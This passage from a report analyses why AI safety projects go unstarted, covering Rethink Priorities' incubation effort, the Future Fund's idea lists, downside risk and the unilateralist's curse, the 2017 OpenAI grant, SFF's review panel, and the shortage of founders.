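Rethink Priorities began a larger attempt two years later. Its Existential Security Team worked on existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In its strategy for the year, Rethink Priorities (2023) set the team a target of five detailed proposals by the end of June and one project launch by the end of October. In June the team narrowed its search to AI, because most of its best ideas were about AI and a smaller field would be easier to learn.

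About 80% of the team's ideas came from outside. Three researchers scored the ideas with a weighted factor model, which rates each idea on several criteria and adds up the weighted ratings. An earlier version, from 2022, used five criteria: reduction in existential risk, cost, tractability (how readily effort produces progress), downside risk, and fit with Rethink Priorities. The team also sorted the 2022 ideas by how much the scorers disagreed, which is a useful check on reliability, but kept most of the results private.

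The researchers spent about two minutes on each idea. They then asked one or two specialists about the leading ones, spent another half-hour on each of the top 30, and published 20 in Rethink Priorities' *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk* in June 2023. This took about 100 hours. They estimated a 40% chance of dropping any one of the 20 after another five to ten hours' work on it, roughly the rate in their previous round.

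That 40% is probably the most useful number in either team's account, because it comes partly from experience. It applies to ideas that had been chosen over hundreds of others and had passed a review by specialists, and finding out which of them fail takes only one more day of reading. But it reflects the judgement of one small team, which may have dropped some ideas because they were unsuitable for that team to launch, not because they were bad.

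Ben Snodin, who led the team, described the results in *Incubating AI x-risk projects*, a December 2023 post. The team started with a longlist of around 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, looked for founders for four, and ended up with one founding team. This took about 2.5 person-years between April and December. Snodin estimated very roughly that five full-time people with similar skills would launch two projects a year.

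The successful idea was a programme to prepare university students who were worried about AI for careers in US policy. It fell under field building for AI policy, one of five areas labelled especially promising in the published list. Rethink Priorities advertised for a founder in September 2023, offering a stipend of $4,500 to $6,500 a month during a pilot. It chose Coby Joseph, who had founded a student charity, and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer who had worked at a software start-up. Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*, the page for a $25,000 grant towards expenses, gives January 2024 as the pilot's planned start. These accounts all date from around the launch, so they show that Rethink Priorities recruited founders but not that the project did any good.

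### Why the team stopped

Snodin gave most weight to money, the difficulty of AI projects, and the supply of founders. Funders had a higher bar than he expected, took longer to decide, and were sceptical of incubation itself. Some weren't sure that the field needed more projects rather than better existing ones, and some doubted that founders do well with someone else's idea. He also thought that new projects had less counterfactual impact when money was tight, because they partly competed with existing organisations for the same grants.

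AI projects were harder to launch than other work on existential risk. Few had a product to sell or gave quick feedback, so ordinary business experience was less useful. Founders needed to know the field and the people in it, and to have a strong personal motivation to reduce the risks, because a badly run project could easily do harm. The team members were generalists with one to five years' experience of existential risk work, and they knew less about AI than about some other subjects.

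The founders the team found were also somewhat weaker than Snodin had hoped, and few knew much about US policy careers. He was especially unsure about this, since the team had run only one full search and could offer little financial security. Rethink Priorities had guaranteed the founders' salaries for up to four months. An experienced policy adviser with a mortgage might well have ignored that offer, so the terms could explain the disappointing candidates as much as any general shortage could.

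In a footnote he added that good projects had been harder to identify than expected. The researchers spent many hours on ideas they eventually judged not worth incubating, and even the better ones needed a lot more work before the team was fairly confident in them.

Snodin also came to doubt the scoring model. As he remembered it, the results were not very different from the team's first intuitions, and the researchers had filled in the scores with little understanding of what each project would involve. If so, the model mostly made those intuitions look more precise. He thought it would have been better to learn in depth what people at the centre of AI risk work believed, because their knowledge of the field outweighed the danger of bias and groupthink. That may be right for judging a particular project, but if every incubator consults the same few people, the incubators' verdicts are no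 longer independent.

At least once, the team did what it considered a fairly thorough investigation, concluded that an area was neglected, and later discovered that it was crowded. Snodin said he now expected such areas to be less neglected than they looked. Several entries on the published list could easily lead to the same mistake. For example, one entry proposed an ambitious database of AI incidents, and its text, but not its title, mentioned that one database already existed and that other organisations, including the OECD, were preparing their own.

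Other ideas addressed real gaps but didn't need a new organisation. Snodin wrote that the team often considered projects, such as a new research agenda, that required persuading an existing group to take them on. A commenter agreed, arguing that established think tanks already have the money, staff and reputation that a new organisation would have to build from scratch. The team's own record fits this quite well. Besides the university project, it started one other project, in AI advocacy, and ran it itself.

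Rethink Priorities then shifted from incubation towards running priority projects in-house. Snodin listed several approaches the team had not tried, including paying promising people to spend a year exploring an area, and training cohorts of founders who could test how well they worked together. Catalyze Impact later ran a programme in London for a cohort of AI safety founders, and eleven organisations took part in the winter of 2024–25.

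### Where the ideas dropped out

| | Matchmaking pilot, spring 2021 | Existential Security Team, April to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas at the start | 15, picked from existing lists | about 300 |
| Ideas examined closely | 15, with patrons | 19 |
| Furthest stage before launch | 1 idea reached evaluation of candidates | 4 ideas went to founder search |
| Founding teams | none reported | 1 |
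| Labour | about 2 person-years, including the fellowship and other pilots | about 2.5 person-years |
| Subject | any longtermist project | AI only, from June |

In 2023, about 296 of the 300 ideas were dropped before anyone looked for a founder. Most of the cut from 300 to 19 reflected limited capacity, since four people could not have run hundreds of founder searches, so it doesn't show that the dropped ideas were bad. The cut from 19 to four is more informative, because the team had studied those ideas properly. However, Snodin did not say how many of the ideas dropped at that stage were poor, how many already had someone working on them, and how many belonged in an existing organisation.

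The causes are also self-reported. People who have just closed a programme are not the best judges of why it failed, and it is more comfortable to blame the funding climate than one's own choice of projects. Both teams were unusually open about their shortcomings, which makes their accounts more believable. But both also said that future incubators should have more experience than they had, and a team of experienced founders with specialist knowledge might have launched several of the same ideas. The evidence comes from two generalist teams, the second of which ran only one full founder search, so nobody can calculate what share of projects go undone for lack of a founder.

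The two attempts support a more modest claim, that a list entry that looks like a neglected opportunity is often only a paragraph. Nobody has yet worked out whether the project makes sense, who else is doing it, or what the first six months would involve. This obstacle comes before anyone could have applied for money, and Coefficient Giving also placed it at that stage.

An estimate of a project's value should include the cost of working all this out. If a person-year costs $120,000 (an invented figure), the labour behind the 2023 launch cost $300,000. The team also set aside about $65,000 to get the new project started. Together, these costs would add only 12% to the cost of the $3 million router software, but would more than quadruple the cost of a $100,000 project. A small project that looks cheap on a list may therefore be cheap only for someone who already understands it and wants to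 do it.

### What became of the Future Fund's lists

Unlike the two incubators, the Future Fund had a lot of money to offer founders. It launched in February 2022 as the longtermist fund of the charitable foundation attached to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. It published a list of project ideas it wanted to support. The Future Fund (2022) then offered $5,000 for any new idea good enough to add to the list, and gave people a week to enter.

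The Future Fund's call for project ideas drew close to 1,000 entries. *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (Beckstead, 2022) announced six winning ideas, a separate $5,000 prize for a longer list, and 15 honourable mentions worth $1,000 each. None of the ideas seemed exceptional enough for a bigger prize. The fund already knew most of the ideas it liked, and the entries helped mainly by explaining an idea clearly or reminding the fund of one it had forgotten. The fund was only a few weeks old, so if the entries contained little that was new to it, paragraph-length ideas were probably not scarce.

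Nobody appears to have published a count of how many entries people later carried out. A fair count would be difficult because many entries describe a broad area and someone might have started a similar project without reading them. FTX, the funder most likely to pay for the winners, went bankrupt in November 2022, so even if every entry had gone undone, we would learn little about their quality.

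The evidence is better about the fund's own list, which it had promoted alongside an open call for applications. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) reported that they had funded 69 of more than 1,700 applications. They believed the list had played a major role in shaping two named projects (a service that polls academic experts and a forecasting project) and "a couple of other cases". So the list played a major role in perhaps four of the 69, and a number of others were closely related to it.

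The fund had also hoped that the list would attract people from outside the field, such as technology founders who had read about existential risk. It mostly didn't, and the applications that interested the fund came largely from people already in the field. A commenter objected that the call was open for only three weeks, too short for someone with a full-time job to develop a serious proposal in an unfamiliar area. The objection is fair, so the result is better evidence about quick calls for proposals than about outsiders in general. But it still counts against the idea that money alone would get the projects on a list done, since the fund had committed about $132 million by the end of June and still found fewer new founders than it wanted.

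The fund was happier with another method, in which it gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to support projects and people they knew about. By mid-June they had made 168 grants, and the fund thought it would not otherwise have heard of most of these opportunities. This was an early judgement by the people who had designed the scheme, and more than half of the budget-holders had not yet made a grant. Still, it suggests that someone who knows a potential founder can find opportunities that a published list misses.

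One reader similarly criticised two of the prize-winning proposals, one to translate effective altruist writing and the other to open shared offices in up to 100 cities. The reader argued that successful local groups have offices and translated books but succeed because of the people who run them. A Japanese translation of a well-known introduction to effective altruism had sold reasonably well but had not led to many projects in Japan. The person who proposed the offices replied that the number of places with competent organisers was rising quickly. Both assumed that the offices would be worth little without competent organisers.

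Two of the competition's ideas, support for independent researchers and independent evaluations of past grants, appeared again on the list that Rethink Priorities published 15 months later, although both had attracted some work by then. Rethink Priorities suggested that the gap in evaluations might persist because few people can judge grants well, and those who can might do more good by making new grants than by reviewing old ones. If so, they are right to make new grants instead, even though evaluations are a good idea.

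## Projects held back because they might do harm

Some ideas stay on the list because the people who examined them thought they were dangerous. An idea can be very likely to succeed and still do more harm than good on average. Suppose the router software has a 95% chance of doing $60 million of good. In the other 5% of cases, thieves break into the start-up that makes it and use the router to get inside every company that installed it, doing $1.5 billion of harm. The expected good is $57 million and the expected harm is $75 million, so on average the software would leave the world $18 million worse off.

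Downside risk is the chance that a project leaves the world worse off than if nobody had tried it. For this software, the decision depends on a small probability that nobody can measure. If it were 3% instead of 5%, the software would be worth about $13 million before subtracting its cost. Careful people could easily disagree about which figure is right, and so about whether anyone should build it.

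### How a safety project can do harm

A safety project might speed up the release of a dangerous AI system, because research that makes AI systems do what people want also makes them easier to sell. Suppose a company will release a system if the risk of a catastrophe is below 2%, while the public, which would suffer most of the harm, would accept only 0.1%. If safety research lowers the risk from 5% to 1%, the company will release a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, exposing everyone to a 1% risk. But if the company would have released the system at 5% anyway, the same research cuts the risk by four-fifths.

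A project can also spread dangerous information. Until the late 1970s, perhaps only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it. They thought secrecy let a security elite control nuclear policy, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries get the bomb. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) suggests that it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake. An AI safety group would face a similar choice if it found a reliable way to get models to explain how to make a biological weapon, because the details that would help companies fix the weakness would also help attackers exploit it.

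Other projects might damage relations with governments and companies whose cooperation later work will need. People worry about this most with public campaigns. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants on behalf of wealthy donors, mainly to reduce existential risk from AI. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the company that runs SFF does not want to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the people who assessed applications for the fund in 2026 objected to its attempts to limit the share of money going to advocacy, arguing that these policies wasted assessors' time, created uncertainty for applicants and might exclude good projects. A campaigner could add that governments often ignore a problem until the public complains about it.

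A weak team can also keep a better one from getting started, because funders and officials may not want a second organisation that does the same job. The same recommender judged SFF itself to be clearly good for the world, leaving aside the similar efforts it might be crowding out. SFF did not shut out similar efforts for good. In July 2026 Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, which distributes grants through a similar process, and both of SFF's main funders backed its first round. But SFF had started in 2019, so if it did discourage a better rival, the harm could have built up for years.

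The first project of its kind may also lock in a poor standard. Suppose the first widely used system for reporting AI incidents counts only actual harm and leaves out near misses. Once companies build it into their software and regulators refer to it in their rules, anyone with a better system must persuade all of them to switch, despite opposition from people whose jobs depend on the old one.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

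People still disagree about whether one of the largest early grants in AI safety did harm. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended giving $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit that worked mostly on advancing AI. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work.

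*OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's public summary of its reasoning for the grant, described the main benefit as the partnership with OpenAI rather than the work the money would pay for. Only a few organisations were trying to build AI that could transform the world, and Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of them. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than groups working only on reducing risk.

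On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI wrote that AI capabilities were probably the most dangerous thing anyone could fund. Another said they would not have made the grant, though they suspected they were missing a lot of context. They thought $30 million was a high price for a board seat and that unrestricted money carried a large downside risk. Karnofsky later said in an interview that the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance.

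The disagreement is partly about how much the money sped OpenAI up. OpenAI had substantial funding from other sources, so the effect may have been small. People also disagree about how much the board seat changed OpenAI's behaviour, which is hard to judge because nobody can observe what the company would have done without Karnofsky. If OpenAI was going to be extraordinarily important, which was part of the argument for the grant, even a slight push in the wrong direction could do enormous harm. The summary includes no estimate of that harm.

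The summary disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations before deciding, and the disclosure doesn't show that friendship affected the decision. But friends tend to share assumptions, so they are not the best people to ask whether a plan could backfire.

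### The most optimistic person decides

Bostrom and colleagues gave the unilateralist's curse its name and used a simple model to show how strong it can be. Several people can each launch a project, and each does so if they think it would do more good than harm. Each person's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. If p is the probability that one person mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the probability that at least one of n people does so is:

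P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a project has a true value of −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person working alone would launch it 16% of the time. With four people the chance that somebody launches it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%, because the project goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is above zero. This happens even though everyone in the model is well-meaning and no one is biased towards action. If the ten people averaged their estimates instead, the average would be above zero less than once in a thousand times.

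Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of land.

The unilateralist's curse is a problem for anyone who publishes lists of undone ideas or recruits founders for them. Suppose ten people have already considered the project worth −1 and decided against it. If a list shows it to ten more, there is again an 82% chance that at least one of them will launch it, unless they take into account that the first ten declined.

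Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, just enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. The simplest way to do this is for them to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This doesn't always work, because they may not know of one another, may still disagree after a full discussion, or may be unable to discuss the project without revealing the dangerous information.

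People can also correct their own estimates. Each person's decision matters only if nobody else would launch the project, so they should ask what it is probably worth if everyone else rated it lower. Suppose the true values of possible projects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread as the errors in people's estimates. If only one person could act, they should go ahead on any estimate above zero. If two people could act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is at least 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. According to the paper, probably few people could do this calculation in real life, where the value of a project is rarely a single number.

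Under their third remedy, people keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for example by following existing rules or holding a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine how it would go. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

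Who gets to vote can bias the result. A vote among people able to launch a project leaves out those who decided early that it was harmful and never acquired the skills. A survey of prospective founders would have the same problem, since people who disliked the idea would have moved on to something else.

*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* considers how well people could do without talking to one another. Suppose any one of fifteen people can publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favourable impression publishes, a bad paper will come out 99% of the time. A thoughtful person would notice that their choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent, and would take that silence as a bad sign. But if everyone stays silent for this reason, their silence is no evidence about the paper,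 and each person should go back to trusting their own impression.

If publishing a bad paper and suppressing a good one are equally bad, one stable solution is for each person with a favourable impression to publish about 15% of the time. The essay's formulas then imply that somebody publishes a bad paper about 43% of the time and that a good paper stays unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so talking to the others helps much more than careful private reasoning, though that also helps a great deal.

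### Too much caution

Most people already face strong pressure not to act alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists loyalty to friends, punishment of dissenters, and lost funding and promotions as sources of this pressure, and argues that a general rule of deference would hold back progress even further. Its examples of people who did good by defying those around them include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. A blog post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), similarly suggests that people's instinct to conform may already offset the curse, in which case a deliberate rule would overcorrect.

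Bostrom and colleagues conceded that it is not at all clear that their principle would have improved history. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the others with access presumably opposed a leak, so under the principle he should seemingly have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. They also suggested that the curse may have done some good in the past by counteracting excessive deference to authority, and that this deference has weakened in science since the Enlightenment.

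A reader of the objection noted that many of the people who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers were involved in the conduct the papers exposed. The model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, so Ellsberg's case may not be a fair test of it.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a project. If a project has a true value of +1 and ten people can each veto it, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them will wrongly veto it. The router software needs a founder, a funder and a company willing to install it, and any of them could stop it by refusing. Good projects are therefore likely to go undone in a field where many people have a veto, even if those people are all well-meaning and fairly sensible.

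AI safety would lose too much if founders and researchers deferred to others on every project. If a mistake would only waste six months, a founder can reasonably try the idea and stop if it goes badly. Funders who preferred short grants with checkpoints made this easier in 2021. But researchers can't take back a dangerous method once they publish it, so they should consult a few well-informed people first.

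### Restraint that looks like neglect

People who decline a project because it could do harm often can't say so in public. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, so a chain reaction could cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell nobody, and others may well have done the same. An outsider could easily have concluded that physicists had missed the idea. Rotblat's silence became known only because he broke it after war began, when he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. He told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project, and later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

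Explaining why a project is dangerous may show others how to do the damage, embarrass a colleague, or anger a funder. Even when funders approve a grant, some of their reasoning can stay private. Open Philanthropy, for example, wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking about the size of its grant to OpenAI. Nobody keeps a public record of projects dropped for fear of harm, so the known cases come mostly from people who went ahead.

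It is easy to excuse inaction on a project by claiming that wise people must have left it alone because of a danger they kept secret. This claim is hard to disprove. The better response is to ask some of those people privately.

### How much harm can a new organisation do?

Ryan Kidd, who works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, argued that the field selects against the risk-tolerant people who tend to start organisations. A commenter replied that AI safety founders should be risk-averse. Investors can back reckless founders because an investor's loss is limited to the money they put in, but the harm from a safety project has no such limit.

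An investor who puts $1 million into each of ten start-ups makes a profit of $20 million if one returns $30 million and the rest fail, because no start-up can lose the investor more than the $1 million put in. A charitable funder who backs ten projects, one of which does $30 million worth of good, can still leave the world worse off, because another might do $50 million of harm.

Kidd thought this exaggerated the danger. He argued that so many people and companies are already trying to advance AI that a new safety organisation would struggle to do significant harm, let alone enough to outweigh its expected benefits. He made clear exceptions for a new frontier AI company and a toxic advocacy group. He had also given an example of the downside of caution. An influential memo in 2022 argued against building a mass movement for AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality, and frontier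 AI companies then grew two- or threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution. The commenter replied that those companies can recruit more easily, partly because they care less whether their staff share a mission.

Kidd's argument is convincing about the risk of speeding up AI, because a small organisation adds little to what a large industry is already doing. It is weaker for the other kinds of harm, since two people can publish a dangerous method and a small team can set a bad standard if it acts first. Neither side counted the safety organisations that had done harm, so the size of the problem remains a matter of judgement. Kidd added that even if founders should be risk-averse, the field should do more to support the few competent founders who are deeply interested in AI safety.

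### A panel for disputed grants

SFF's 2026 round gives a rough idea of how often doubts about harm arise. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs SFF, can refuse to facilitate a grant, and says it is most likely to do so when it thinks the downside risks outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it invited nine outside organisations to join a panel reviewing 30 to 35 proposed grants. Its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that it wanted outside advice because people disagreed about whether some grants would do more good than harm. Recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals that year. If the panel's cases all came from that pool, roughly one proposal in six was sent to the panel.

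We can't tell from that share how many of the projects were actually dangerous. The share may also be unusually high, because it comes from a single fund in a year when that fund was trying to limit advocacy grants.

Each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, and could add comments. The process resembles the majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues recommended, except that the result isn't binding. The company first said the panel could approve or veto grants, but later called this a miscommunication, for which its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility. Manifund reported that Ashkie also said the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the company had not facilitated some applications that evaluators had recommended.

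The panel's members are the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, the Foundation for American Innovation and five organisations that chose to remain anonymous. Survival and Flourishing Corp typically tells SFF's recommenders how many opinions were positive or negative, but only its own staff and the funders see what each organisation wrote. This lets members speak freely about groups they may work with or compete against for money. However, an applicant may never find out who objected or why, and others with the same idea may learn nothing from the refusal. The company expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more chaos, because it thinks more grants would then carry serious downside risks.

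## The shortage of founders

Even a sound and harmless idea needs someone to spend years on it. Coefficient Giving has publicly searched for founders since late 2025 because it believes that ideas and money are available but founders are missing. If that is right, the fact that nobody has started a project is only weak evidence against the idea.

### What a founder has to combine

The founder of an AI safety project has to know enough about how AI could cause a catastrophe to judge which work would help prevent one. They also have to hire and manage people, persuade funders to trust them, and be willing to give up a secure job.

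The results of safety work are hard to observe, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for its 2026 founder search adds that even a company's revenue may not track the good it does. Experts also disagree about basic assumptions. Founders face these problems in addition to the ordinary difficulties of a start-up.

People outside the field can find it hard to earn trust. *What's wrong with grantmaking* quotes questions a funder might ask about an applicant, such as how competent they are and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. An outsider may have excellent references from people the funder has never heard of. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS recalled that he made many of his connections at a workshop in the winter of 2021–22. Without that workshop, he would probably have struggled to expand MATS.

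Requiring all of this at once shrinks the pool of founders quickly. A commenter on lukeprog's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety, though a grantmaker at the funder thought the number was higher. Suppose all 1,400 understand the risks, one in ten could build an organisation, funders would trust half of those, and one in five of the remainder would leave their job. That leaves 14 people. The shares are invented, but according to the same post, Coefficient Giving had dozens of projects it wanted someone to start.

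The calculation treats the requirements as independent, and they probably aren't. Funders tend to trust people who have already built something, which makes the pool larger than 14. But those people often have the best jobs, so they may be the least willing to leave.

Funders could get more candidates from the same group of people by offering better pay. If that doubled the share willing to leave their jobs, there would be 28 candidates. Two founders can also meet the requirements together. For example, a security engineer who knows little about AI catastrophes could start a project with a researcher who has never hired anyone. Coefficient Giving asks for only one of several strengths, such as machine learning expertise, experience of building security-critical systems, or a good record of spotting talent.

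### Too many researchers, too few employers

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had just started Apollo Research, guessed that between two and twenty times as many capable people wanted to work on AI safety as there were places for them. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one included those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He based the estimate on his own hiring round and on rejections he had seen elsewhere, and admitted that he had no solid method. As a new founder, he also had an obvious reason to think the field needed new organisations.

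Hobbhahn thought many of these people would quickly join a new organisation if somebody else committed to leading it. But few people could both build an organisation and direct its research, and large AI companies usually hired those with the most research experience. He also suspected that funders were waiting for good opportunities while possible founders hesitated to start anything because funding had become scarcer.

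He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people a starter package worth $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year. He thought little would be lost if a group failed, since its members could look for jobs at other organisations and many of them would otherwise have had no job in AI safety. Critics said the field needed better research plans more than it needed new organisations. He replied that people could learn to direct research by extending other people's work for a year while they developed their own plans.

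AI safety can have a surplus of researchers and a shortage of founders at the same time. Most people who would be good employees would never start an organisation, so one additional founder can employ several of them. For the same reason, the number of applicants for AI safety jobs is a poor guide to the number of people who could lead a new project.

### Coefficient Giving goes looking

In its late-2025 notice blaming most of the field's gaps on a lack of promising applications, Coefficient Giving also called for:

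- policy advice and advocacy in important countries that the field had neglected
- better model specifications, which set out how an AI company wants its model to behave
- tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use
- ways for companies and countries to defuse a crisis
- software for building and running frontier models almost entirely inside protected computing environments

The notice advertised for recruiters to find founders for such projects and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. By May 2026, according to lukeprog, the funder's AI teams had moved more of their effort into creating new organisations because many critical gaps still hadn't attracted good applications.

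On 9 September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened its first public call for founders, *Project Tailwind* (2026). *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors and deposit insurance. AI had nothing like this until recently. The project's team is looking for "philanthropic founders", who care more about solving big problems than about making big profits. It is also starting a talent scouts programme, paying for successful referrals, and holding pitch days and workshops with other organisations.

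Applicants can choose from a list of initiatives that the funder wants someone to start. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, Scott Alexander described the scope as technical AI safety and the infrastructure around it. Founders can also pitch ideas of their own, and Coefficient Giving expects the best founders to have strong opinions about what to do. The money comes in three sizes:

| Stage | Amount | Period | Purpose |
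|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | launch and expand an organisation |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | not fixed | back an exceptional founding team, or expand an organisation with a strong record |

Hobbhahn's package for five people would have cost between $500,000 and $1.5 million, within the pre-seed range. Founders don't need a registered organisation to get pre-seed money, and they can ask for the next stage of funding after three months if the work is going well. They can pay competitive salaries, and the funder encourages people who are hesitant mainly because of pay to get in touch anyway. These terms are far better than the four months of guaranteed salary that Rethink Priorities offered in 2023.

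Anyone thinking of applying should first talk to people who may already be doing the work, and can use pre-seed money for this. Like Snodin, the funder thinks some projects belong in an existing organisation, and it would also like to hear from people who want to start a new team inside one.

It is too early to judge the results. Manifund's bulletin of 1 November, less than eight weeks after the launch, named no organisation that had received money through Tailwind. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes two other new organisations that the funder had recently backed. It gave $160 million to Resolution, an alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who has won the Fields Medal, to set up an institute that encourages other mathematicians to work on AI safety.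 The approval came 12 days after their first conversation. The funder can move very quickly for a founder of that standing, but we can infer little from this about how it will treat a capable engineer whom nobody on its staff has met.

### What the field rewards

Kidd blames the shortage partly on incentives. He argues that AI safety researchers often get more status and pay than founders, and better access to offices and advisers, so an ambitious newcomer does best by becoming a researcher. He traces these incentives to the movements that popularised AI safety, whose founders were largely academics and individual technologists. Their culture admired people who made original discoveries more than people who raised money and managed others. He also criticises the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for mostly interviewing founders who do a lot of research, and grantmakers for sometimes deliberately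 holding back young organisations' growth.

Kidd supports this with figures from MATS. Applications from would-be mentors are growing by 50% a year, and those from would-be trainees are growing even faster, but the number of working researchers is growing by only 25%. Kidd would like the field to be 10 to 100 times as large within eight years, which would take annual growth of between 33% and 78%. At 25% a year, it would be about six times as large.

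The figures show that the queue is growing but not why. If people are waiting because too few organisations can employ them, more founders would help. If the additional applicants are less suitable, more founders would mostly produce organisations with weak staff. Kidd calls his post "a lot of hot takes" and points out his conflict of interest as a founder. He gives no salary figures, so it is hard to tell how much pay matters. He sees the many founders in research-heavy roles as a sign of what the field rewards, but research experience may also have helped them pick good projects.

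He recommended that funders invite proposals for new organisations and give examples of what they want. Tailwind did both ten months later. If the main problem was that nobody asked, or that founders were paid too little, the number of founders should rise fairly soon. A difference in status would take longer to change.

### Encouragement or judgement?

A commenter with long experience evaluating grants agreed with Kidd that more people should start organisations, but thought his reasons were weak. The commenter argued that if the aim was only to employ more people, the large existing organisations could hire many of them. The commenter thought the best safety organisations came from people who also wrote a lot and developed their own understanding of the problem.

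A business founder with a poor idea eventually runs out of customers, but an AI safety founder can keep going for years as long as funders stay convinced, so more depends on the founder's own judgement. The commenter feared that young people told simply to start something in AI safety would build reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that AI companies use to train their models. Such a business can sound vaguely related to safety while speeding up the companies it sells to. The commenter therefore wanted founders to show strategic judgement by publishing their thinking, or to spend a substantial period learning from someone who had.

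Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas thoroughly, but said this need not mean publishing research or writing on forums. He knew of only two companies from the AI safety community that sold training data or environments, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. The commenter replied that this business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two.

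Kidd's count suggests that the feared outcome was rare up to 2025, though he made it quickly and decided for himself which organisations promoted safety. The commenter's standard is also hard to apply. Another reader asked how to recognise good strategic judgement and got no answer. Funders may think a founder wiser just for sharing their views.

They also disagreed about whether a fast-growing field can keep its standards. Kidd thought it could, because funders and training programmes can turn weaker applicants away. The commenter answered that rejected applicants who feel entitled to a place stay, learn what the selectors look for and imitate it, which makes every signal of talent less reliable. The commenter compared this with a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and so will pay only an average price, which drives the owners of good cars away.

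Growth in applications can lower the average quality of accepted founders even if nobody cheats. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are good, and a funder accepts 80% of the good ones and mistakenly accepts 10% of the others. It accepts 16 good founders and 8 poor ones. Then publicity brings in 1,000 applicants, of whom 40 are good. With the same accuracy, the funder accepts 32 good founders and 96 poor ones. To keep its original two-to-one ratio, it would have to accept only 1 in 60 poor applicants instead of 1 in 10, even as more of them learned how to look good.

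The figures are invented, but Kidd and the commenter argued over a real case, MATS. Kidd said that it had raised its bar with every programme for four years. The commenter found it obvious that the typical participant had got worse over the last few cohorts, and claimed that half of them could not explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd disagreed. He reported that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. The commenter pointed out that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the selection, and suspected that ratings had risen because newer mentors cared mainly about technical skill.

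They may both be right, because they were measuring different things. Kidd acknowledged a shift from theoretical work towards experiments, and said trainees now probably spend less time reading about strategy than they did three years earlier. That may be fine for someone joining a research team, but a founder has to decide what the team should work on. Applicants are also much more tempted to game the selection for a $2 million grant than for a place on a course.

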